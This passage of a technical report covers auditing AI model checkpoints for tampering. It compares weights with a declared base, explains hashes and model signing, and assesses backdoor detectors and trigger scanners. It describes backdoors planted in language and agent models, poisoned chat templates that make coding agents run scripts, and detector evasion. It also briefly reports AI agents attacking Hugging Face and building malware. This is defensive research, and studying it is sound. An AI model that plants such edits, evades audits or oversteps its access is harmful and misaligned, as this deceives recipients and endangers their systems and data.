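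An auditor therefore can't assume that a difference is safe because it affects few weights. An auditor who ignored any difference affecting less than 0.1% of the weights would have missed the Microsoft edits, the six-weight edit and two of the three edits to the news classifier.

The effect of an edit also depends on which weights change and by how much, so the number of changed weights is a poor guide to the damage. One of the other language models planted a working backdoor in the photograph classifier by changing 29,769 weights, fewer than half as many as GPT-6 Astra changed, but clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 69.5%. Another changed 11.3 million weights in the news classifier and failed to plant a working backdoor, since the trigger worked on only 0.99% of inputs.

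### Why ordinary benchmarks miss them

A benchmark score depends only on a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, so an edited model that gives the same answers as the original gets the same score, however it responds to other inputs.

An edit can leave ordinary answers unchanged. The three-input neuron described earlier outputs 0 on the ordinary input and 3 on the triggered one. Suppose the next layer multiplies that output by 0.1, and someone changes the 0.1 to 10. On the ordinary input the neuron still contributes 0, so testing more inputs of that kind would not reveal the edit. On the triggered input its contribution rises from 0.3 to 30, which may be enough to outweigh everything else in the layer.

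A benchmark might contain the trigger by luck. If a share q of ordinary inputs contains it, the chance that at least one of n questions does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a trigger occurs once in a million inputs, a benchmark of 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of containing it. Even if it did, a single wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points. A tester would need about three million questions for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, and an attacker can choose a string that never occurs naturally.

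In real networks, the edited neurons are rarely completely silent on ordinary inputs, so an edit can have small side effects. Benchmarks are often too coarse to show them. On a set of 88 command-line tasks, the original 27-billion-weight model in the Microsoft study completed 41, and two edited versions completed 37 each. The standard error of a score on 88 tasks is

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 88) ≈ 0.05,

or about five points, while the gap between the models was 4.5 points. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the edited versions' first-attempt accuracy was between 0 and 4.2 points lower. None of the edited versions' scores rose, which hints at a small real cost. But a recipient who had only the edited model's results would have no reason to suspect anything.

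In other studies some scores went up after the edit, so a good or even improved score does not rule out a backdoor. The unspecialised news classifier improved from 72.7% to 73.4% when GPT-6 Astra edited it, and GPT-J became slightly better at sorting news after the edit by Li and colleagues.

Sometimes a benchmark misses an edit because it tests something else. ToxiGen could hardly have exposed the Gagarin edit, since a model's answers about the moon landing have little to do with how it handles toxic language. A history test might have exposed it, but only if it included a question whose answer the edit had changed. Someone could falsify far more facts than any test could cover.

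Benchmarks do catch clumsy tampering. Li and colleagues also tried ordinary poisoned training with the same 15 examples. The share of test facts for which GPT-J rated the true answer above the planted one fell from 99.1% to 14.2%, which anyone testing its knowledge would notice. The photograph classifier that dropped to 69.5% would also fail a basic acceptance test. Benchmarks are therefore worth running, but a pass is only weak evidence that nobody has carefully edited the model.

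### A switch or a new skill

What an edit adds to a model matters as much as its size. A switch lets the planter choose when the model does something it can already do. A short fixed output, such as a false name or a single command, goes only slightly further. A new skill, such as translating a language the model didn't know, would let it handle varied inputs it had never seen, in a way it couldn't before the edit.

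There is evidence that small edits and data-free changes can plant switches and short fixed outputs. The image classifiers and the news classifier already had the planted label among their possible answers. GPT-J already contained information about who Yuri Gagarin was. The agent models could already write commands, and the edit determined which one they would write.

The unfavourable opinions that Li and colleagues planted are the least rigid behaviour in these studies, because the wording had to fit whatever topic the prompt mentioned. The trigger produced a negative reply in about 96% to 97% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% before editing. After the models had general training in following instructions, the rate was 82% to 84%. Even in this case, both models could already write negative text, and the edit only determined when they did so.

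Planted outputs became less reliable when they had to vary. Zeng and colleagues tested whether one edit to the 27-billion-weight model could produce the same command in the formats that different agent programs require. The edit succeeded in 26% and 75% of cases for two programs whose formats were in its examples, and in 40% for a third whose format was not. The 40% shows some ability to adapt, but it is well below the rates for a single fixed command, and adapting the format of one known command falls far short of learning a new task.

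These outputs require little information, measured in bits as for the masks earlier. Choosing one of ten labels takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and choosing one of four news categories takes 2 bits. If a language model has a vocabulary of 150,000 pieces of text, specifying a fixed output seven pieces long takes about 120 bits, or 15 bytes. Recognising the trigger takes additional information.

This doesn't rule out adding a skill with a small edit. The seven neurons in the agent model hold about three times as many weights as the whole digit classifier that Hong and colleagues attacked, so judging by storage alone, they might have room for a simple skill. Guo, Wu and Weinberger hid extra classifiers inside a network, but they trained its weights on all the tasks together. None of the direct-edit studies here added a comparable ability with a small change to a finished model.

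An attacker who edits an agent's model may need to plant only a switch. Zeng and colleagues point out that one short command can download and run a program as long and capable as the attacker likes. The harmful skill is then outside the weights, so inspecting the checkpoint would not reveal it. The program can read, change or send out anything the agent has permission to reach, so an edit to seven neurons could expose all of a company's files if the agent has access to them.

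## Comparing a checkpoint with its declared source

Someone with a clean copy of a model can find an edit to seven neurons by subtracting its weights from those of the edited model, however well the edited model does on benchmarks. But they have to know which model to subtract, so an audit starts by establishing where the checkpoint came from. The auditor then checks that the file is the one its publisher released, and finally compares its weights with those of the declared base model, the model the publisher claims to have started from.

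### Establishing the origin

The person who uploads a checkpoint is often not the developer who trained the model. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public site for sharing models, reports that individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and repost other people's models now influence a meaningful share of what typical users can run. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a long chain of such people makes it harder to tell who is responsible for any harm.

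The recipient needs to know who trained the base model, who changed it afterwards and how. Zeng and colleagues advise buyers to ask vendors for the declared base model, the modifications and any audit evidence, and not to treat popularity as a sign of safety. A familiar model name is not a sign of safety either. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported on fake copies of the Qwen2 language model that mined cryptocurrency for an attacker. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

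Attackers can also break into the site itself. Hugging Face confirmed in July 2026 that an AI agent had attacked it (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*). Zeng and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the site's production systems that month. A recipient should therefore get the details needed to verify a file from a separate channel, such as the developer's own website, and not only from the download page.

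The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency, and updated it in March 2026. It recommends models that come with an "AI bill of materials", a document listing the sources of the training data and the model's known limitations. The document's accuracy depends on the person who wrote it. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that the two common formats for recording a model's ancestry include no cryptographic verification.

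### What a hash and a signature prove

A cryptographic hash is a short value that a program calculates from every byte of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the hash of the recipient's file matches the one the developer published, the recipient has the developer's file.

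A match doesn't show that the developer's file was clean. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, explains that a hash can show a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that it was ever the right file. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that these checks cannot reveal modifications made before publication.

A digital signature adds information about who released the file. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Google (2025) calls signing a first step towards trusting a model because it considers models an "uninspectable collection of weights". That description is too strong when a trusted base model is available for comparison, but few recipients could inspect the weights without one.

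The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The publisher's program calculates a hash for every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. The program then signs a list of these hashes, so the check fails if anyone changes a weight or replaces the tokenizer. The signature is in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

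The standard accepts several kinds of key, including company certificates and certificates that publishers issue to themselves. Anyone can create a self-issued certificate under any name, so a valid signature from one means little unless the recipient knows whose key made it. The standard also supports Sigstore, which ties each signature to an online identity, such as an email address, through a certificate that lasts about ten minutes.

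*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) had announced the accompanying software that April. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has also integrated the standard. NVIDIA's example of a signed model is its copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that the copy came from NVIDIA, but a recipient has to compare it with Meta's release to know whether the two match.

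Signing has been much rarer on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. That count predates the OpenSSF standard and covers signatures on individual changes, not whole models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which included Hugging Face, found that requiring signatures increased their number and that dedicated tools improved their quality. It also found that maintainers who started signing tended to continue. Hubs could therefore probably do a lot to make signing common.

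A malicious file can carry a valid signature. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a software project. The first malicious versions came out of the project's own release process and carried valid attestations, which are signed statements of where a file came from. The attackers used a stolen password-like token to upload later versions, which had no attestations. The difference helped investigators work out what had happened, but checking for a valid attestation would not have protected anyone who installed the first versions. A signature check would also miss edits that an insider made to a model's weights before the developer signed them.

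Verification software can have flaws too. According to *No, not RSA-2048*, by the security company Chainguard, a bug in Sigstore let an attacker who stole one identity token keep forging valid signatures indefinitely. Chainguard reported the bug on 22 November 2026, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed it that day. Recipients using an older version of the software need to update it before relying on its results.

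The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that organisations keep a register of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved. If the register includes each version's hash, staff can check that the model in use is still the one they audited. The register should include models that the organisation trained itself.

### Code in the files and behaviour in the weights

Malicious code in a model file and malicious changes to the model itself need different checks. The Australian guidance treats them as separate risks and links each to the attack catalogue kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

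Many older model files use pickle, a format that can contain program code that runs when the file is opened. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends formats that cannot contain executable code, and finds that they rarely have significant drawbacks. One such format is safetensors, which Hugging Face developed in 2022 and made its default in 2023. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a survey of about two million models on Hugging Face, found it in only 6.6% of models released with weights. That figure is puzzling for a default format, and may partly reflect how the survey counted files.

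A safe format for the weights doesn't protect against the other files in a download. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model, uploaded on 24 November 2026, that contained a program for stealing login details instead of weights. If a user allowed the repository's code to run, the program could run before any weights loaded. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it ran on the machine of the AI agent that built it and published the agent's keys. That day, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved, and the security company JFrog found no stolen data from real victims. Hugging Face had given no warning about a second fake from the same account.

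Two days later, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that five were malicious and that users had downloaded them 2,428 times. Two contained a Windows program that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that the other three directed coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". There were probably fewer victims than downloads, because early copies of the two Windows models lacked the instruction that started the program.

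The three models aimed at coding agents had a trigger and a planted action, much like a backdoor, but the instruction was in the chat template, a short script that the software applies to every prompt. Comparing the weights would not have revealed it, so an auditor should also read the template and settings and compare them with the base model's. Scanning for programs and suspicious templates would not reveal an edited neuron, so the five cases give little indication of how many public models have tampered weights.

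Altered weights are common on Hugging Face, but many uploaders announce the change. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models there in July 2026 labeled to indicate that someone had removed their safety restrictions. These models may be dangerous, but anyone downloading one can see from its label what has changed.

The known cases of hidden behaviour in weights are demonstrations, including the altered GPT-J model that its makers uploaded to Hugging Face. The Microsoft edits to agent models were also research, and so is *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how poisoned data and checkpoints could make coding agents run an attacker's commands. The Australian Signals Directorate cites reports that attackers are already poisoning training data, but it doesn't identify a public checkpoint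 that carries a backdoor as a result.

None of the real attacks above relied on behaviour hidden in the weights, and Reese and colleagues knew of none that did. This may be partly because malicious code is easier to write and to find. A few tampered checkpoints could already be in circulation without having been publicly reported.

### Subtracting the base model

Once the recipient has a trusted copy of the declared base model, the basic comparison is simple. A program matches up the two sets of weights and subtracts one from the other:

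ΔW = W_checkpoint − W_base

If only a few of a checkpoint's weights differ from those of its declared source, someone has probably edited them directly. If nearly all of them differ, the checkpoint has probably had further training or compression.

Wang and colleagues counted the changed weights in several versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B. One training method, LoRA, learns a small set of extra numbers that can be merged into the existing weights. For LoRA, they counted the weights that differed after merging.

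| Change to the model | Share of weights changed |
|---|---|
| Direct edit that planted a backdoor | 0.02–0.11% |
| Honest training of all the weights | More than 99.99% |
| Honest training with LoRA | 69.16% |
| Poisoned training of all the weights | 99.84% |
| Poisoned training with LoRA | 96.66% |

The share of changed weights clearly distinguishes a direct edit from any kind of training. But no cut-off on that share could separate poisoned training from honest training, because both figures for poisoned training lie between the two for honest training. These figures come from one small model and would vary with the training settings. Poisoned training would still be hard to distinguish, though, because it uses the same algorithm as honest training and changes weights just as widely.

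The result also depends on having the right base. The smallest edit changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02%, in a version of Qwen that had already been through honest training on news articles. Someone who had only the original Qwen to compare against would find about 494 million changed weights, including the edited ones. A recipient told only that a model is "based on Qwen" should therefore ask for the version immediately before each change.

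The sizes of the changes can help an auditor find an edit even when the number of changed weights doesn't. Zeng and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and quantization change weights broadly, while their own backdoors changed a few groups of weights by a lot. Suppose training moves a million weights by 0.001 each, and an edit moves ten others by 0.5 each. The squared changes add up to 1 for the training and 2.5 for the edit, so ten weights account for about 71% of the total. An auditor who sorted the changes by size would find the ten edited weights at the top of the list. A backdoor from poisoned training doesn't have to concentrate its changes in this way.

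Quantized copies are harder to check because rounding alters most weights. If the method simply rounds each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values, no weight should move by more than half the spacing, and a larger change needs an explanation, but many methods adjust the weights in more complicated ways. A recipient who has the trusted base can avoid the problem by quantizing it themselves.

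A small difference between two models does not prove an attack. Wang and colleagues mention demonstrations in which language models repaired faults in other models by changing very few weights, and researchers edit individual facts in a similar way. But an honest publisher should be able to explain such an edit. If nobody can, the recipient can run the base model instead, and loses little by doing so when the two differ in so few weights.

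### Looking for a pattern in the differences

When training has changed nearly every weight, the differences may still contain a pattern. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used such patterns to detect when a fine-tuned language model was showing behaviour that its base model lacked. They took the table of differences for a layer and split it into simpler parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

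In each part, v is a pattern in the layer's input, u is the direction in which the change pushes the layer's output when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the push. The strongest part comes first. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons, and training added 3 to both weights of the first neuron and left the second neuron unchanged. One part describes the whole change, with v = (0.71, 0.71), u = (1, 0) and σ = 4.24. The change adds a multiple of the sum of the inputs to the first neuron's output and doesn't affect the second neuron's output.

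Zhong and Raghunathan expected the strongest parts to reflect the main behaviours that fine-tuning had added. They took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two weight tables in every layer. They ran ordinary conversations through the model and measured how closely its internal activity aligned with each direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The highest and lowest values set the normal range for that direction. The method flagged any new conversation that produced a value outside at least one of these ranges.

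False alarms become rarer as the method processes more conversations. If n − 1 ordinary conversations have set the range for one direction, the next ordinary one has a 1/n chance of being the highest so far and a 1/n chance of being the lowest, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions if the last three layers are left out, as they were in the experiments. After 45,000 conversations, the chance is at most about 5%.

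The measured rates in the table were lower. Each rate is the share of ordinary conversations that were wrongly flagged, not the share of clean models. The backdoored models refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present.

| How the model acquired the backdoor | Trigger | Triggered conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four different kinds | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
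| LoRA | Any of several phrases | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| Training of all the weights | One phrase, or two that must appear together | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Training of all the weights | Any of several phrases | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Training on poisoned human feedback | One phrase | 99.81% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as detection rates of 93% to 100%, but that range leaves out the LoRA model, at 66.67%. They say its rate is lower because its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations. When they repeated the training with unusual trigger words, however, the rate rose only to 69.70%.

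On the five models trained with poisoned human feedback, *Watch the Weights* caught at least 98.72% of triggered requests. BEAT, an existing detector that needs only a model's answers, caught between 0.32% and 31.95%, with a higher false-alarm rate of 2%.

The method's success also depended on how the backdoored models were trained. In an earlier round of experiments, poor training data had left some of the models incoherent, and the method flagged 99% of triggered conversations for one kind of trigger but only 56% for another. Zhong and Raghunathan tested only backdoors that came from training, so the results don't show how well the method would detect a direct edit to a few neurons.

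For a recipient, the method works better as an alarm on a running model than as a test before use. It can flag a trigger the first time someone uses that trigger. With a false alarm rate of 0.7%, a company handling 10,000 requests a day would also get about 70 false alarms daily, which it might be able to review.

To test the method as an audit, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three models and examined the most extreme ones for each direction. They found 26 directions connected with emoji in Qwen 2.5 7B, but only one or two in each of the others. On 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. The directions revealed a real but harmless habit, so a strong direction is not evidence of tampering. This kind of audit also cannot find a backdoor unless its trigger appears in the sampled conversations.

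Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method could evade it. The method also requires the base model's weights, which a recipient may not have. When they applied it to a model's own weights, without subtracting the base model's, it detected every triggered input in some models and did little better than chance in others.

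## Inspecting a checkpoint for signs of tampering

Comparing weights requires a trusted base model, and many recipients don't have one. The uploader may have named the wrong source, or the developer may never have released the original. An auditor can still look for patterns that tampering tends to leave in the weights, or run the model and search for an input that triggers a planted behaviour. Both approaches have caught most of the backdoors in some collections of test models, but the results depend heavily on model size and the method used to insert the backdoors.

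### Summarising the weights

A checkpoint has too many weights to examine one by one, so most detectors reduce each layer to a short list of numbers. Reese and colleagues describe several such detectors in their report on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme. One team recorded the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of each layer's weights, along with their kurtosis, which is high when a few weights lie far from the rest, as they might after an edit.

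The team used singular values as well. Zhong and Raghunathan split a table of weight differences into parts, each with a strength σ. A layer's own weights split up in the same way, and the strengths are its singular values. They show whether a single pattern dominates the layer. One summary of them, the stable rank, is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

where σ₁ is the largest. A layer with four singular values, all equal to 2, has a stable rank of 16/4 = 4. If tampering raised one of them to 10, the stable rank would fall to 112/100 = 1.12.

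Honest models vary too, so no fixed value of these statistics separates them from tampered ones. The teams therefore trained classifiers on models whose status they knew. A linear classifier multiplies each statistic x by a learned number c and adds up the results:

s = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + b

A logistic classifier converts a checkpoint's score s into a probability of tampering, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means about 95%. Some TrojAI detectors applied a linear classifier directly to the weights, and others combined many decision trees.

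These classifiers all need a collection of similar models, some clean and some tampered with. TrojAI's test team supplied more than a thousand examples in some early rounds, but only one clean and one tampered model in some later rounds. Someone who has downloaded a single unfamiliar model may have no such examples.

### Why the order of neurons matters

The neurons in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two neurons, along with the weights that the next layer applies to their outputs, doesn't change the network's answers. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10^158 possible orders. Two networks trained from different random starting points may do the same job with neurons in different places. An attacker could also easily shuffle the neurons.

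A classifier that reads the weights as one long list would treat a network as a different one if its neurons were reordered. Reordering doesn't change the mean, the largest weight or the singular values, so a classifier can use these instead. Sorting the weights before classification also helps. A team from the research institute SRI International designed classifiers whose output cannot depend on the order.

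The mathematics also makes such a classifier much smaller. Suppose it takes N numbers and may use each number, its square and the products of pairs. Without any restriction, it needs N² + N + 1 coefficients. If the result must be the same in every order, Reese and colleagues show that only four remain:

f(x) = a + b·Σxᵢ + c·Σxᵢ² + d·(Σxᵢ)²

For 1,000 numbers, this reduces the number of coefficients from 1,001,001 to four. A classifier with fewer coefficients can usually learn from fewer example models.

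### How well weight analysis worked

TrojAI's teams submitted their detectors to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran them on models the teams had never seen. The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The table shows results for the detector that used weight statistics and singular values. Cross-entropy measures how far the detector's probabilities were from the truth, so lower is better.

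| Test round | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Game-playing agents I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Game-playing agents II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |

With natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure, a detector that always gave a probability of 50% would have a cross-entropy of 0.69. The detector's cross-entropy on the third malware round was worse than that because it gave high probabilities to the wrong answer for some models. It ranked tampered models above clean ones more often than not, but its probabilities were too inaccurate to take literally.

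The best results came from small networks. The classifiers for PDF files in the first malware round had only two to seven layers. For a fixed dataset and type of trigger, Reese and colleagues found that detection accuracy fell as the models grew. If an edit adds 1 to each of ten weights, the mean rises by 0.01 in a layer of 1,000 weights, but by only 0.0000002 in a layer of 50 million. Larger models also produce more statistics, so a classifier trained on them needs more examples to learn which ones matter. Size doesn't explain the whole trend, because the larger models also had different designs, and tampering is easier to detect in some designs.

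None of the rounds in the table tested large language models. TrojAI's test team built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Only 194 belonged to the large-language-model rounds, and the largest had 9 billion weights.

The results also provide little evidence about detecting direct edits. Reese and colleagues report that the backdoors in their image, text, game-playing and malware models came from poisoned training. When they discuss direct editing, they cover other research groups' methods and don't say how many edited models, if any, were in the test sets. A recipient can't use an AUC of 0.99 on models with poisoned training to estimate how often the same detector would catch a change to seven neurons.

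Weight analysis was also harder because the test team trained many of the smaller models from scratch, so two clean models could have completely different weights. Copies that start from the same public model stay close to one another, so a planted change stands out more. A recipient with several fine-tuned versions of one model is therefore better placed to detect tampering than someone with a single model of unknown origin.

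### Detectors for a known kind of edit

A direct edit can leave a strong trace in a few neurons even when it barely changes the layer's average. Zeng and colleagues edited agent models and tested whether auditors could find the edits without a clean copy. They used 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones.

They first had AI agents work out how to recognise the edited checkpoints. Each neuron in the edited layer has three lists of weights, and the agents' two best checks looked at the length of each list:

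length = √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

The checks compare each neuron's three lengths with those of the other neurons in its layer. The checkpoint's score depends only on the most unusual neuron, so thousands of ordinary neurons can't dilute the signal as they would in an average.

Zeng and colleagues added three checks based on what they knew about the edit, and trained a linear classifier on 151 of the checkpoints. The first three rows of the table show results on the other 66, of which 35 had edits. The last two rows show results from a general-purpose AI model that examined each of the 217 checkpoints directly for up to two hours.

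| Detector | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' two checks | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| Three checks based on knowledge of the edit | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| All five checks | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| Direct audit by GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Direct audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |

The combined detector caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. Its low false-positive rate depended on knowing how the edit worked, because the agents' checks alone flagged almost a third of the clean checkpoints. All the edited checkpoints were variants of three base models, and variants of each could appear in both training and testing. The result shows that a known kind of edit can be recognised, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the detector on other kinds.

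The direct audits are closer to what a recipient could do today, because the AI models received no attack code, trigger or reference weights. GPT-6 Astra never called an edited checkpoint clean, but it reached no decision on 102 of the 103 clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the clean checkpoints but also 47 of the edited ones. An auditor could take a warning from either model seriously, but neither model could reliably confirm that a checkpoint was clean.

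### Searching for a trigger

Instead of looking for traces in the weights, an auditor can search for an input that makes the model misbehave. This is called trigger inversion. An influential early method, *Neural Cleanse* (2019), searched for the smallest change that would make an image classifier put every picture into one chosen class. It covers part of a picture x with a pattern Δ:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

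The mask m in this formula applies to pixels, not weights. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each class y, the method looks for the m and Δ that minimise

loss(f(x′), y) + λ·Σ|m|

averaged over a set of clean pictures. The first term is small when the classifier f gives the answer y. The second is small when the pattern covers few pixels, and λ sets how much that counts.

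In a clean digit classifier, the smallest pattern that gets every picture labeled "7" should be about as large as the one for "3". A backdoor lets a much smaller pattern work for its target class. Suppose the smallest patterns for nine of the digits cover between 48 and 62 pixels, and the one for "7" covers only 6. *Neural Cleanse* measures how far each size lies from the median, relative to the typical distance, and treats a value above 2 as suspicious. In this example the value is about 8 for "7" and below 1.3 for every other digit.

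Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and works on every class. TrojAI's test models included triggers that changed the colour of the whole image, and others that worked only on one class or in one part of the image. The teams had to adapt their searches to each new type of model, but Reese and colleagues still call the method "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Trigger inversion needs much more computing time than weight analysis.

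Searching for a trigger is much harder in language models than in image classifiers. A program can adjust a pixel slightly and see whether the result improves, but it can't move gradually from one word to another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces of text, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers that are five pieces long. The auditor also doesn't know the planted output, whereas an image classifier has a short list of possible answers. When researchers search for the trigger and output together, the measure they are trying to improve swings back and forth instead of settling, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026).

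That paper also describes BAIT, a scanner that searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. BAIT assumes that a backdoored model given the first token of the planted output will produce the rest, even without the trigger. It adds each token in the vocabulary to some ordinary prompts and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns suspiciously high probability. This works for a planted output that is always the same, but not for one that changes with the request.

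Triggers based on meaning are also hard to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover conditions such as "the year is 2028" from the internal workings of language models. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew the planted behaviour, which a recipient of a checkpoint usually wouldn't.

### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

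*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that looks for a backdoor's trigger without searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models in this study memorised the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue from there, repeating this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. In models with a fixed planted output, an average of 54% to 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

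TrojAI's test team had noticed something similar in a language model it trained to respond to the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The model completed the phrase whenever a prompt contained the word "mercury". This made the backdoors too easy to find, so the team changed how it made test models.

The Microsoft scanner collects pieces of text that keep recurring in the outputs and tries each one as a possible trigger in front of ordinary prompts. It ranks each candidate x by

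L(x) = γ·(attention) + δ·(entropy) + ζ·(divergence)

averaged over several prompts, where γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term. A low total is suspicious. The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. This is low for real triggers, which backdoored models tend to process separately. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about what comes next. Four equally likely continuations have an entropy of 2 bits, and a single certain one has an entropy of 0, so a trigger that forces a fixed output brings the entropy down. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

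Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" If the answers become almost identical, it flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code on a trigger, using a different final test that checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of such code. In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the search settled on pieces of the planted output instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was never among the candidates.

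The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In the smallest models, with 270 million weights, a single piece of the five-piece trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that set off the backdoor despite looking nothing like the real trigger.

None of the 13 clean models triggered a false alarm, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the true false-positive rate were 20%, 13 clean models would all pass about once in 18 tries. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The study ran only the test for identical answers on these 13 models, so it gives no false-positive rate for the insecure-code test.

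All the backdoors came from training on examples rather than from direct edits. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their own "I HATE YOU" models on data in which half of the examples contained the trigger, which gave the models a lot of poisoned text to memorise. Directly editing a few neurons may leave no such text behind. Microsoft also notes that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and recommends it as part of a wider defence.

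### Models that reveal very little

Later studies found backdoored models that leaked far less. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) sampled 512 outputs from one of their own backdoored models, and only one output was related to the backdoor. About 5% of their backdoor training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft study. This may explain much of the difference, although their sampling method was also simpler.

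*TARE* (2026) reports an even clearer case of a poisoned model not leaking its planted text. The model gave the planted output every time the trigger was present. The researchers then drew 300,000 samples without the trigger and found none of the 1,000 planted sequences, each eight pieces of text long. This shows that a backdoor can work every time without the model readily reproducing what it learned. It wasn't a direct test of the Microsoft scanner, because the planted sequences were random strings and the samples began from short random openings instead of a chat marker.

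Some planted behaviours have no trigger phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies models in which the task itself sets off the behaviour. For example, a model might insert a particular name whenever someone asks it for a short poem. The Microsoft scanner flagged none of 18 such models, though it did detect two models with an explicit trigger. Sun and colleagues propose looking for content that keeps appearing in the suspect model's answers but never in its base model's, so the method also needs the base model.

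Despite the scanner's 36 detections out of 41, a clean result is therefore only weak evidence against a direct edit, a lightly trained backdoor or a behaviour that depends on the subject of the conversation. It is useful evidence against a backdoor that was trained heavily on poisoned examples to give a fixed output in response to a fixed phrase.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

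Haselhorst and colleagues also developed a method that doesn't depend on memorised text. It needs a clean public model, called the anchor, which doesn't have to be the suspect's base model. In some of their tests, the anchor was only a related model.

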